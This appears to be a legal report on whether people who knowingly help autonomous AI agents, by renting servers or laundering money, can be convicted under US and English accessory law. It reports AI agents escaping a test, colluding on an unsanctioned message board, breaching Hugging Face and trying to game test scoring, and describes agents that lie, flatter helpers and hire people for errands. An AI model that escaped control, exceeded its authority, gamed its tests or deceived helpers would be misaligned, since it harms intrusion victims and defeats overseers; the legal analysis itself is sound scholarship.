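# Criminal Law for Deterring People from Knowingly Aiding Autonomous AI Systems

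## What it means to help an AI system that acts on its own

Criminal law punishes people who help with crimes as well as those who commit them. In the United States and England, someone who drives a burglar to a house, or keeps watch outside it, can receive the same sentence as the burglar. Legislators did not have AI agents in mind when they wrote these rules. AI agents are programs, built on large AI models, that can use computers, spend money and write to strangers. An agent may pursue something that nobody asked it to. If a person then rents it a server, or turns its cryptocurrency into dollars, that person may be helping with what anyone would ordinarily call a crime, but no court can convict the agent.

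In this section, a *helper* is a person who gives an AI system money or access, works for it, or hides it, knowing that it is an AI and broadly what it is doing. An *autonomous AI system* is one that is pursuing a course of action no human directed or approved. Many writers use "autonomous" more loosely. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, applies the word to an AI system's ability to complete objectives with limited or no human input, control or oversight. An agent that plans and books a holiday is autonomous in that sense, but not in the narrower sense used here, because a person asked for the holiday.

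The same paper mentions AlphaGo, the program that beat professional players of the board game Go. AlphaGo chose its own moves, but a person had to place the pieces on the board. Much of the help at issue here similarly involves a person providing a physical act or a signature that software cannot.

The argument for aiming criminal law at helpers is that the threat of prison can deter a person. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers holding AI agents themselves responsible for crimes and finds the idea unsatisfying on practical grounds. A trade-press summary of that paper, Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, explains that an agent can reappear as a copy, or under a new account, before any enforcement action reaches it. A human helper, such as Dana in the invented case at the end of this section, can't escape enforcement that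 way.

### The vocabulary of criminal liability

Most crimes have two parts. The *criminal act* (*actus reus*) is the conduct, or failure to act, that the law forbids. The *guilty mind* (*mens rea*) is the state of mind that must accompany it, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, depending on the offence. Someone who picks up the wrong suitcase at an airport by mistake has taken another person's property but did not intend to steal it. Under most ordinary American criminal statutes, as Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains, a defendant acts knowingly if he or she is aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal. Not knowing that the law forbids the conduct is not a defence.

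The Crown Prosecution Service's *Secondary Liability*, the guidance that English prosecutors follow, defines a *principal* as someone who performs or causes the criminal act with the required guilty mind. An *accessory*, or accomplice, is guilty of the same offence because they helped or encouraged it. The driver and the lookout are accessories to the burglary. In England, the Accessories and Abettors Act 1861 lets a court punish accessories as principals, and in the United States, 18 U.S.C. § 2 does the same for almost every federal crime.

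Even slight help can make someone an accessory. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020), an overview for the US Congress, an accessory need not contribute to every element of the crime, but merely being present or knowing the perpetrator is not enough.

An accessory must also have a guilty mind. English law requires that he intend to assist or encourage the crime and know the facts that make it a crime. The Crown Prosecution Service gives the example of a man who urges a friend to take a bicycle without permission and return it later. If the friend keeps it, the friend is guilty of theft, but the man is guilty only of the lesser offence of unauthorised taking, because he never encouraged anyone to keep the bicycle. But an accessory need not know exactly which crime will be committed. In *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell*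 (1978), the defendant guided a car of men to a terrorist attack without knowing whether they meant to shoot or to bomb, and the court held him liable. American courts use an older formula, which requires the accessory to take part in the venture as something he wishes to bring about and to try to make it succeed. He must also know of the offence early enough to withdraw.

The timing of the help also matters, because American law ordinarily treats help given after the crime as a separate and lesser offence, called *accessory after the fact*. It covers a person who knows that someone has committed a federal offence and helps the offender avoid arrest, trial or punishment. The maximum prison term is generally half of the principal's.

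An accessory's guilt is therefore *derivative*, meaning that it depends on an offence someone else committed. The Congressional Research Service writes that the American rule on aiding and abetting "requires two guilty parties". Prosecutors do not have to name the principal or convict anyone else, but they must show that the offence took place. The English guidance likewise assumes that every offence has at least one principal, even when nobody can say who it was.

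### Why an AI system cannot be the guilty party

Under current law, an AI system cannot be the principal because it has no *legal personality*, the status that lets a human being or a company own property, be sued or stand trial. Krook adds that an AI agent has neither the legal capacity to act nor a guilty mind. The Law Commission says the lack of legal personality contributes to many of the legal problems that AI raises. It also warns of "liability gaps", where no natural or legal person is liable for what an AI system does (quoted in Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?*, 2025). The commission proposed no reforms, but said that a future project might examine criminal liability for the acts of AI.

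Some American states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024), and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* adds Tennessee. These laws mostly confirm the existing position, since courts in the other states could not try a piece of software either. It is harder to say how far the lack of a legally recognized principal protects a human accessory, but the helper may in any case commit other crimes as the principal.

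### Knowing and unwitting helpers

Krook imagines an AI agent that divides a terrorist attack into tasks and hires a different person for each. One buys fertiliser and another buys a backpack. Others rent storage space, find out where a major sporting event will take place, and buy tickets to it. Each task is lawful, and none of these people knows what the others are doing.

The law calls someone who performs part of a crime without a guilty mind an *innocent agent*, and treats whoever used them as the principal. In the old English case of *Saunders and Archer*, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. She didn't know it was poisoned, and the court convicted Saunders of murder. The doctrine places guilt on the planner, so if the planner is an AI system with no human behind it, there is no person to convict as the principal.

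Unwitting errand-runners are a serious problem, but the threat of punishment cannot deter them from a crime they do not know about. This report is about people who help knowingly. Krook mentions an in-between group, workers who suspect a crime and prefer not to ask, and courts can treat this *wilful blindness* as knowledge.

### How realistic the situation is

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) dates the agents' escape onto the open internet to 9 July and the breach to 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and described about 17,000 actions taken with little or no human direction. Another law firm, Alston & Bird (2026), called it perhaps the clearest example reported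 so far of a fully autonomous AI intrusion into someone else's working systems.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI for six days to produce it. They found that roughly 1,200 agents were using an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass tasks that were often impossible to complete honestly. These figures are approximate because METR had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, and it describes those tools as often unreliable.

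METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. The incident therefore fits the narrow definition of autonomy. OpenAI had told the agents to hack test targets, but nobody had directed or approved an attack on Hugging Face.

Slabe (2026) writes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that a human who did the same would have committed a series of offences, and that the agents' conduct was "criminal in substance" but "unreachable in law". Slabe's remedy, like the FRONTIER Act then before Congress, concerns AI companies. The incident is a poor guide to how a person comes to help an AI system, because the agents were working inside OpenAI's own test, so nobody had to rent them a server, and the help that METR describes came from other agents.

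Online labour markets provide better evidence of contact between agents and people. RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people for errands and other tasks. In December 2026 it advertised more than 787,000 profiles. Krook reproduces an agent's listing for somebody to meet "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings that were public on 20 February 2026. Of these, 99 (32.7%) had arrived through channels built for software rather than through the website. The median pay was $25 per worker. They found six kinds of abuse among the listings, including credential fraud and identity impersonation. They note that a listing sent through a software channel does not prove that an autonomous AI posted it, since people can use these channels too. They have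 direct evidence of abuse by human operators, but only suggestive evidence of agents acting beyond their instructions. Earlier studies they cite had already estimated that around 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, where humans hire humans, were abusive.

A later count supports the same conclusion. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 779 listings that advertised an actual task in a snapshot from 31 May 2026. Almost half (48.5%) required action in the physical world. Only 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and those appeared under 20 displayed names. Requesters had already cancelled more than half of the 779, and two rival markets were nearly empty. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, warns against generalising from the early figures and lists liability for unlawful or dangerous tasks set by an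 agent as an open question. Agents can hire people through these platforms, but the trade is small, and humans probably post most of the listings.

In Mehta and Deshkumar's data, the platform's records marked 300 of the 303 requesters as human, including every one that had used a software channel. Workers had no reliable way of telling who their employer was or whether it was an AI. Most people who do an errand for an AI agent on such a site therefore probably don't know it, and a prosecutor would need other evidence, such as the messages between the worker and the agent, to prove that a helper knew.

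A web search in early December 2026 found no prosecution of anyone for knowingly aiding an autonomous AI system, though a single search could miss a sealed or little-noticed case. The closest result was a criminal investigation of OpenAI in Florida. *When AI advice enters a murder case* (Currier, 2026), citing a Politico report, says the state's attorney general claimed that ChatGPT had given significant advice to the man suspected of a fatal university shooting, and that a person in its place would face a murder charge. The alleged help went from an AI to a human rather than from a human to an AI, as it did in *R v Chail* (2023), where the court sentenced a young man whom a chatbot had encouraged in his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II.

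### Dana's case

There is no decided case to work from, so this example is hypothetical. An AI agent is running outside its developer's control, and no person directs it. It contacts a woman named Dana and tells her what it is and that its funds come from break-ins into computer systems. Dana agrees to help, rents servers for it in her own name, and converts $400,000 of stolen cryptocurrency into dollars.

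Her reasons differ between three versions of the story:

- Dana is paid $60,000, or 15% of the sum that she converts.
- Dana is unpaid, and helps because she pities the AI.
- Dana believes that AI systems have a right to be free, and that she is helping one to exercise it.

In each version, Dana does the same thing and the agent tells her the same thing. Criminal law generally separates motive from the guilty mind, so pity is no defence if she knew what she was assisting and meant to assist it. But her motive may greatly affect whether the threat of prison would have stopped her.

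The money comes from break-ins that have already happened. Nobody can aid a crime that is over, although hiding its proceeds may be a separate offence. The servers, however, could assist future break-ins. To treat Dana as an accessory to those, a prosecutor would have to show that she knew more than the source of the existing money.

In a variant of the case, a human user ordered the break-ins and the agent carried them out, so the agent is no longer autonomous in the narrow sense. Krook regards the criminal user as the straightforward case. By Help Net Security's count of his results, it is the only one of twenty combinations of actor and scenario that produces direct criminal liability. Ten others depend on somebody's state of mind, and nine produce no liability. Dana's conduct is the same as before, and she may never have heard of this user. But a court could now find a person guilty of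 the break-ins, and the ordinary law of accessories could link Dana's help to that person's crime.

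## Proving what the helper knew

Dana could know that she is dealing with an AI, that no human directs it, and that it gets its money by breaking into computers. For most of the charges available today, a prosecutor needs to prove only that she knew about the crime. To convict her of aiding and abetting, a jury must find that she knew the facts that make the break-ins criminal. Conspiracy requires that she knew what crime she was agreeing to, and money laundering requires that she knew the money came from a crime. The terrorism statutes require that she knew about the group or the attacks she supported. None of these offences has an element about artificial intelligence.

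If no human directed the AI system, there may be nobody for Dana to be an accessory to, whatever she believed. A legislature could make her knowledge matter by creating a crime of helping an AI system while knowing that it acts without human direction. Prosecutors would then also have to prove that she knew she was helping an AI system and that no human was directing it.

### Knowing the facts and knowing the law

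In *Johnson v Youden* (1950), the English judge Lord Goddard held that an accessory must "at least know the essential matters which constitute that offence". The accessory need not know that those matters amount to a crime, because ignorance of the law is no defence for accessories or principals. In Dana's case, the essential matters would include the fact that the agent enters computers without their owners' permission, but not the fact that the intruder is software.

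As in the *Maxwell* case, Dana need not know the details either. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 10 Interactive key cases* describes a man who supplied oxyacetylene cutting equipment that burglars used to break into a bank. He admitted foreseeing something illegal but denied knowing exactly what. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction, holding that knowing the type of crime is enough, though knowing only of "some illegal venture" is not. So Dana knows enough if she understands that the agent will use her servers for more break-ins, even though she has never heard of the victims. If she thinks it only needs somewhere to run, she does not know the type of crime, even though she knows about the earlier break-ins.

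Suppose instead that she thinks the agent might use the servers for break-ins. Krook discusses a user whose agent goes on to commit a larger crime, and relies on an older English rule from *Chan Wing-siu v The Queen* (1985). Under that rule, a participant in a joint crime could be liable for a further crime he foresaw as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned the rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence of intention.

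American federal law is similar for crimes that a person must commit "knowingly", but some statutes say "willfully" instead. An article on Mondaq about crimes by AI agents quotes an appeals court as saying that "willfully" requires proof that the defendant knew his conduct violated the law. Just Security lists copyright and export controls as areas where this higher standard may apply. If Dana sent restricted computer chips abroad for the agent, she might therefore have the defence that she didn't know it was illegal, but she would not have that defence for helping with the break-ins.

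### Knowing about a crime and wanting it to succeed

English law gives little protection to people who knowingly help with a crime but do not care whether it happens. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1958), Mr Justice Slade said the prosecution must prove that the accessory knew the essential matters and, with that knowledge, assisted or encouraged the offender. Mr Justice Devlin observed that a person who sells a gun knowing that the buyer will use it to kill someone is an accessory to the murder. An English prosecutor would not have to show that Dana hoped the break-ins would succeed.

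The traditional American formula, under which an accessory must take part in the crime as something he wishes to bring about, seems to require more than knowledge. In the leading modern case, Justus Rosemond and two companions went to a park to sell a pound of marijuana, and the buyer punched one of them and ran off with the drugs. One of the sellers then fired a handgun, but witnesses disagreed about which. Prosecutors argued that even if Rosemond was not the shooter, he had aided the separate offence of using a gun in a drug crime.

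In *Rosemond v. United States*, Justice Kagan (2014) wrote that a person who actively takes part in a criminal scheme, knowing its extent and character, intends that scheme, even if he dislikes part of it. She gave the example of a getaway driver who argues for robbing a convenience store but goes along when the others choose a bank. The driver has the intent needed to aid a bank robbery, whether he takes part "with a happy heart or a sense of foreboding". The Dana who pities the agent and wishes it would earn its money honestly is in much the same position.

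The Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's judgment and sent the case back because the trial judge had not explained to the jury that a helper must know early enough to withdraw. Kagan called this *advance knowledge*. Suppose Dana rents a server in January, believing it is for research, and learns in March that the agent is using it for break-ins. She did not intend to aid the break-ins in January and February. If she keeps paying the monthly bill, a prosecutor has a much stronger case that she intended to aid those in April.

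The ruling covers people who actively participate. In a footnote, the Court declined to say when someone who helps only incidentally can be convicted, such as a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the gun will be used. Justice Alito, dissenting in part, pointed out that some of the Court's earlier cases required purpose while others seemed to accept knowledge, and that the majority had not chosen between them. US law is therefore still unsettled on whether a supplier who knows about a crime but is indifferent to it is guilty of aiding it.

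Two later civil cases favour such suppliers. Relatives of a man killed in the 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, alleging that the companies knowingly let the terrorist group ISIS use their platforms. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), because aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong and the companies had treated ISIS much like their other users. The Court also said that weaker proof of either knowledge or assistance calls for stronger proof of the other.

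In the second suit, the Mexican government accused seven American gun manufacturers of aiding illegal sales to traffickers. Justice Kagan (2025) wrote for a unanimous Court in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* that the allegations showed indifference rather than assistance. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales, and by its own account the manufacturers dealt with honest and dishonest shops on the same terms. An ordinary merchant does not become an accomplice merely by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods. The suit was civil, but its outcome depended on the federal criminal law of aiding and abetting, so defence lawyers can rely on the reasoning in a prosecution.

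Kagan contrasted the manufacturers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the Court had upheld in 1943. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales was sending one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. It used special discounts and high-pressure selling, and the authorities had already warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

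A hosting company that has thousands of customers, and knows that a few are probably AI agents doing something illegal, resembles the gun manufacturers. Dana, by contrast, has one customer, which has told her where its money comes from. Her position would be even worse if she helped the agent avoid detection. Just Security makes the same distinction between two American prosecutions. Employees of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, rewrote prostitution advertisements and coached the advertisers on getting past the site's moderators, and five of its officers pleaded guilty or were convicted by juries. FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies the same way it shipped other customers' parcels, and the government dropped that case four days into the trial.

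The most useful guide to inferring purpose from knowledge is a California decision about a telephone answering service. Louis Lauria knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. He had personally used the services of one of them, and knew that she paid for 500 calls a month. Justice Fleming, in *People v. Lauria* (1967), found this ample proof of knowledge but not of an intent to further prostitution, and the court threw out the conspiracy charge. He listed circumstances in which a jury may infer that intent:

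- The supplier has a stake in the crime, for example because he charges the criminal an inflated price.
- The goods or services have no lawful use.
- The criminal buys far more than any lawful business would need, or such sales make up a large share of the supplier's trade.
- The crime is a serious one.

Lauria charged normal prices for a service that also had lawful uses. Only nine or ten of his customers were prostitutes, and prostitution was a misdemeanour, a less serious class of crime than a felony. Dana's servers also have lawful uses, but the paid Dana keeps 15% of what she converts, so she earns more when the agent steals more. The unpaid Dana has no such stake, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the seriousness of the break-ins. Fleming thought that someone who kept supplying an answering service to a known heroin distributor or kidnapper might be liable on knowledge alone, but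 he left open whether that holds for every felony. His opinion does not bind federal courts.

In *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, Sheppard (2026) applies *Lauria* to the opposite situation, in which a chatbot helps a human killer. She attributes the result to Lauria's having no intent or stake, but omits what Fleming wrote about serious crimes, which matters most for a helper who takes no money.

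### The worker who asks no questions

Suppose a man collects parcels from a locker and forwards them for an AI agent, for five times the usual pay. The parcels carry a different name each week. He suspects that they contain stolen goods but never asks.

The US Supreme Court set out the test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it (decision text from FindLaw). The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the test could extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

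The odd names and high pay would help prove the parcel man's belief, but his silence probably would not satisfy the rest of the test. The National Law Review's *Turning Blind Eye to Critical Facts Leads to Induced Infringement* explains that the Court rejected a looser standard, under which a known risk and "deliberate indifference" to it were enough, because that standard did not require active efforts to avoid the truth. The result would be different if the agent offered to explain the parcels and he replied that he would rather not know, or if he deleted its messages unread.

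Krook's suggestion that a "don't ask questions" attitude might supply the guilty mind therefore holds in American courts only if the worker also did something to stay ignorant. English courts may infer knowledge when a defendant shuts his eyes to the obvious, as *Johnson v Youden* illustrates. That wording does not clearly require a separate act of avoidance, so the parcel man may be easier to convict in England.

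In both countries, wilful blindness counts only if the helper was blind to the fact that makes his help criminal. Suspecting that his employer is an AI doesn't prove this, since AI agents can also hire people for lawful errands, such as delivering a cold drink. Wilful blindness also substitutes only for knowledge, so to convict him of aiding and abetting, the prosecutor must still prove that he intended to help. That is harder with a worker on a small flat fee than with someone on commission. He would be easier to convict under an offence of *recklessly* helping an AI system, which would cover a person who consciously ignores a risk.

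### Three mistakes Dana might make

If Dana thinks the agent is a human hacker, her mistake does not help her against an accessory charge, because she knows about the break-ins and the essential matters are the same whoever commits them. If the lack of a human principal defeats that charge, it does so regardless of what she believed. But a new offence that required her to know she was helping an AI would not cover her.

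Dana may also mistake a human for an AI. A thief could pose as a runaway agent to win her sympathy, or to make her believe that nobody will be prosecuted. This mistake is easy to make on sites such as RentAHuman, where nearly all the requesters in Mehta and Deshkumar's data were marked as human. It makes the prosecutor's work easier, because a person committed the break-ins and Dana knowingly helped that person. Her belief that the thief could not be prosecuted is a mistake about law, so it is no defence.

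The harder case is a lie about the work itself. If the agent tells Dana that companies paid it the cryptocurrency as rewards for finding security flaws, and she believes it, she does not know about any break-in and so lacks the guilty mind. This is true even if most people would have seen through the story, though a jury may doubt that anyone believed something very foolish. If the agent admits the break-ins but tells her that they are legal because no human carried them out, she knows all the facts and has been misled only about the law, so she would be guilty of any ordinary offence that requires knowledge.

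Krook writes that a mistaken belief might protect workers who think the AI's activity is legal. His example is *Cogan and Leak* (1976), in which a husband led his drunken friend to believe that the wife consented to sex with the friend. The friend was mistaken about a fact, so the case does not help Dana if Dana's only mistake was about the law.

### What chat logs can prove

A conversation between Dana and the agent could be unusually good evidence. It would show what the agent told her, when, and how she answered. The dates would help establish advance knowledge. Krook imagines an agent telling a worker that its human asked for one thing but that it has decided to ask for another. From a single message like that, the worker would learn that the employer is an AI and that it has departed from its instructions.

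The messages can serve as evidence only if someone kept them. Krook cites *New York Times v. Microsoft* (2025), a civil case, as precedent for courts ordering that AI chat logs be preserved. But if an agent is running outside its developer's control, there may be no company with a log to preserve, and the agent could alter its own copy. Investigators would then depend on Dana's phone or her messaging service.

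The log is better evidence of what Dana was told than of whether it was true. If the agent wrote that no human was directing it, the message shows that she was told this, but the agent might have been lying or mistaken. To prove the break-ins, a prosecutor would need other evidence, such as the victims' records or the movement of the stolen cryptocurrency.

If the agent often lies, Dana also has a plausible defence. Suppose it had already claimed to be a bank, a dead programmer and a branch of the Swedish government. She could say she thought its confession about the break-ins was another lie. The prosecutor's best reply would be that $400,000 in cryptocurrency then arrived and she converted it.

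Agents may also flatter their helpers, which makes their replies weak evidence of what a helper believed. Krook reports that in *R v Chail*, a chatbot answered a young man's account of his plan to kill the Queen with "That's very wise." If Dana writes "this is all legal, isn't it?" and an equally agreeable agent says yes, its answer is poor evidence that she had honest grounds for believing so. Her question may even suggest that she had doubts, although asking is the opposite of wilful blindness. If the agent praises her as a brave partner in its break-ins and she sends back only a thumbs-up, a jury shouldn't read too much into the praise. Her own words and conduct are much stronger evidence of what she intended. Taking 15% of the money would help the prosecution. Renting the servers in her own name would help the defence, because someone who knew they were for break-ins would have had good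 reason to use another name.

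## Accessory liability when the main actor is not a person

Suppose Dana drives a human burglar to a house. To convict her as an accessory, a prosecutor has to show that the burglar broke in intending to steal, that her driving helped him, and that she had the necessary guilty mind. Her guilt is derivative because it depends on the burglary he committed.

If an autonomous AI agent breaks into a computer, the prosecutor may be unable to show that anyone committed a crime. The main US federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the offences in England's Computer Misuse Act 1990 apply to "a person". General rules of interpretation in both countries extend those words to companies, but not to software. Dana's lawyer can therefore argue that a break-in that no human directed is not an offence, and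 that Dana cannot be guilty of aiding an offence that did not happen.

No court seems to have ruled on this argument. It is strong against an ordinary accessory charge and weaker against some of the alternatives, particularly in England.

### Principals who escape conviction

Capps's *Rethinking Accomplice Liability* explains that under the old common law, a court could not try an accessory until it had convicted the principal, so an accessory to murder went free if the jury acquitted the killer. Both countries have abandoned that rule. In *Standefer v. United States* (1980), an oil company executive had paid for holidays for a tax official who audited the company. A jury acquitted the official of accepting some of the gifts, but the Supreme Court upheld the executive's conviction for aiding him. The executive's own jury had found that the official committed the offence, and the other jury's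 verdict did not bind it.

An accessory can also be convicted when the principal is missing, as long as the jury is sure that somebody committed the crime. A break-in by an AI agent is more ambiguous than most burglaries, because an agent following a human's orders could leave the same traces as one acting alone. Krook observes that when a user hides behind a shell company or a private network, the hired helper may be the only identifiable human, which gives the police a strong incentive to hold the helper responsible. But on an accessory charge the uncertainty favours Dana, because if a guilty human principal is necessary, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that there was one.

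Dana's situation is closer to that of someone who deals with a person incapable of crime. In *Walters v Lunt* (1951), an English couple faced a charge of receiving a stolen tricycle from their seven-year-old son. The law then treated children under eight as incapable of crime, so the boy had not stolen the tricycle and his parents could not be guilty of receiving it. Receiving is a different offence from aiding a theft, but it also depends on somebody else's crime.

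Krook does not address this distinction. He writes that a person who helps an AI agent while working with it can be an accessory, because an accessory can be guilty even if the principal is not. That rule holds when a jury has acquitted the principal. The cases Krook relies on all involved human principals, so they do not establish that the rule also holds when the principal is software.

### The wording of the accessory statutes

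Section 2(a) of the federal criminal code (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2011) covers anyone who commits a federal offence or who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures its commission". England's Accessories and Abettors Act 1861 applies a similar list of verbs to "the commission of any indictable offence". Neither provision expressly requires that a human commit the offence. A prosecutor could argue that an offence occurs whenever the forbidden event occurs, whatever caused it.

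*Innocent Agency* (Alldridge, 1990) records the view that an accessory's liability derives from a wrongful act rather than from a crime for which somebody could be convicted. This view would help the prosecutor. It works well when a killer is insane, since the killing was wrongful even if nobody can blame the killer. It is harder to apply to an AI agent, because software has no legal duties and so arguably cannot commit a legally wrongful act. The prosecutor would also still have to explain how the agent falls within "whoever" or "a person" in the hacking statute.

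Many American states base their criminal codes on the American Law Institute's 1962 Model Penal Code, whose wording is even less helpful to the prosecutor. Under section 2.06, an accomplice is someone who, with the purpose of promoting an offence, aids "such other person in planning or committing it". A court can convict an accomplice even if the other person has an immunity, was never prosecuted, or was acquitted. The section also covers anyone who causes an "innocent or irresponsible person" to perform the criminal act. Each of these rules refers to another person, and the code defines "person" to include humans and, where relevant, corporations and associations. A state court would have to interpret the text very broadly to include an AI agent.

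### Innocent agents

Innocent agency is the doctrine that made Saunders a murderer in the poisoned-apple case of *Saunders and Archer*. 6KBW, a London barristers' chambers, describes it as an apparent exception to derivative liability. Under the doctrine, the court disregards the innocent person's part in the crime.

The case also involved a knowing helper, Archer, who had advised Saunders to poison his wife and had supplied the poison. The court did not hold Archer liable for the child's death, because he had agreed only to help kill the wife. A helper could use the same defence if an AI agent departed from the plan it had described to her.

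In *Cogan and Leak*, the husband, Leak, made his wife have sex with Cogan, who believed that she consented. A jury convicted Cogan of rape, so Krook's statement that he "was not charged" is incorrect. The Court of Appeal later quashed Cogan's conviction because the jury had found that his belief was genuine, though unreasonable. The court upheld Leak's conviction for aiding and abetting. It also thought that prosecutors could have charged Leak as a principal who had used Cogan as an innocent agent.

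The difference between these two routes to Leak's guilt matters for offences that only certain people can commit. In *R v Millward* (1994), a farmer failed to maintain the coupling between a tractor and its trailer, then sent an employee to drive them on the road. The trailer came loose and killed someone. The employee did not know of the defect, and a jury acquitted him of causing death by reckless driving. The farmer was not in the tractor, so it would have been odd to call him the driver. The Court of Appeal instead upheld his conviction for *procuring* the offence, meaning that he had set about making the forbidden act happen. It was enough that the employee had performed the act, even without a guilty mind.

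But there has to be such an act. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus conductor signalled to his driver to reverse, and the bus hit two pedestrians. The court quashed the conductor's conviction for aiding careless driving because the driver had reasonably relied on the signal and so had not driven carelessly.

An autonomous break-in could fall under either decision. If the criminal act is "access to a computer without permission", the act took place and only the guilty mind is missing, as in *Millward*. If it is "a *person* obtaining access without permission", the act did not take place, and Dana is in the conductor's position. The wording of the hacking statutes favours the second description, but a judge could prefer the first on the ground that the victim suffers the same intrusion whether a person or an AI system breaks in.

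Even if the judge accepted the first description, the prosecutor would face the larger problem that innocent agency and procuring do not obviously cover someone who only helps. In all the cases above, the convicted person brought about what the innocent one did. Leak arranged the rape, and Millward sent out the tractor. Krook quotes Glanville Williams's textbook, which compares the innocent person to a puppet. In Dana's case, the AI agent chose the victims, planned the break-ins and asked Dana for servers, so she helped with the agent's existing plan rather than using the agent to carry out her own.

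Her position would be worse if she had proposed a victim, or had copied the agent onto the server and started it running. Her case would then be more like Millward's, and the prosecutor could argue that she put the agent to work.

### Whether the AI's choice breaks the causal chain

American federal law has a broader provision for people who act through others. Section 2(b) punishes as a principal anyone who willfully causes an act that would be a federal offence "if directly performed by him or another". Dana would have committed an offence if she had hacked the companies herself, so this part of the test does not require the AI agent to be a person. An explanatory note from the 1948 revision of the code refers to crimes carried out through an "innocent agent or instrumentality", and software fits the word "instrumentality" more easily than "agent".

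This makes section 2(b) the most promising federal basis for liability when the principal is not a person. Its weak point is the word "causes", because the prosecutor must show that Dana's help caused the break-ins, and the defence can reply that the agent's own decisions did.

*Accomplice Liability* (Capps, 2020), a doctoral dissertation, sets out the best-known theory of why another person's decision matters, which the legal scholar Sanford Kadish published in a 1985 article. Suppose that Alice pays Peter to take Violet's wallet. Violet loses the wallet partly because of Alice's payment, but Peter's voluntary action comes between the two. On Kadish's account, such an action is an *intervening cause*, which prevents the law from treating Alice as having committed the theft herself. The law of accomplices instead makes her guilty of the theft that Peter committed.

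Now suppose Peter programs a drone to take the wallet. Peter commits theft, although he never touches the wallet and may be asleep when the drone takes it. A drone does not act voluntarily, so it cannot break the chain of causation between Peter and the theft.

As Capps reconstructs the argument behind the theory, people are morally responsible for an action only if they chose it freely. Earlier events do not determine a freely chosen action, so on this view nothing causes it, including anything an accomplice does. Kadish set out this reasoning without endorsing it. The House of Lords reached a similar result in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), holding that a man who handed a filled syringe to an adult drug user had not caused the user's death, because the user had freely chosen to inject himself.

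An AI agent resembles Peter in some respects and the drone in others. It may compare several companies before choosing one to attack, and even its developer may be unable to predict the choice. But Kadish's account depends on whether the intervening actor is responsible for the action, and unpredictability does not establish responsibility, since the roll of a die is also unpredictable. As long as the law does not hold AI agents responsible for anything, a court that follows Kadish should treat the agent like the drone, so its decisions would not break the causal link between Dana's conduct and the break-ins.

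The defence could reply that events other than human choices can also break a causal chain. If a man leaves his victim unconscious on a beach and a freak storm brings a tree down on the victim, the man may not be responsible for the death. But that argument works best for events that nobody would expect. The agent told Dana how it got its money, so another break-in would be no surprise.

The defence has a better argument about how much difference Dana made. An accessory can be guilty even if her help was slight and the crime would have happened without it, but causation usually requires more. If the agent had six other helpers and could have rented a server from any of them in minutes, the break-ins might have gone ahead without Dana. A prosecutor who switches from section 2(a) to section 2(b) no longer needs a guilty principal but may have to prove a closer link between the help and the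 crime. That link is fairly easy to prove if Dana started the agent on a server from which it launched the attacks, but difficult if she paid one of its many bills.

Capps thinks the usual account of intervening causes demands too much, because the argument about free will confuses a *sufficient* cause, which explains an event completely, with a *contributing* cause, which explains only part of it. Even a free choice has contributing causes, since nobody could choose anything if their parents had not conceived them. When the drone takes Violet's wallet, Peter's programming is only a contributing cause, along with the loose pockets of Violet's trousers, and he is still a thief. On this view, the law could say that an accomplice helped to cause the crime even when the principal was human. Dana could then be a contributing cause of the break-ins whether or not the agent's choices are free, although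 a court would still have to decide whether a small contribution is enough.

### Charges that do not depend on a completed crime

English prosecutors can also use Part 2 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007*, which creates offences of encouraging or assisting crime that the helper commits as a principal. Under section 49(1), the helper can be guilty whether or not anyone goes on to commit the crime. If Dana rents a server for an agent's break-in and the developer shuts the agent down before the break-in happens, she may still have committed an offence.

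There are three versions:

- Section 44 applies if she intends to encourage or assist an offence. It is not enough that her help had this as a foreseeable consequence.
- Section 45 applies if she believes that the offence will be committed and that her act will assist it. She need not want it to happen.
- Section 46 applies if she believes that one or more of several offences will be committed but does not know which.

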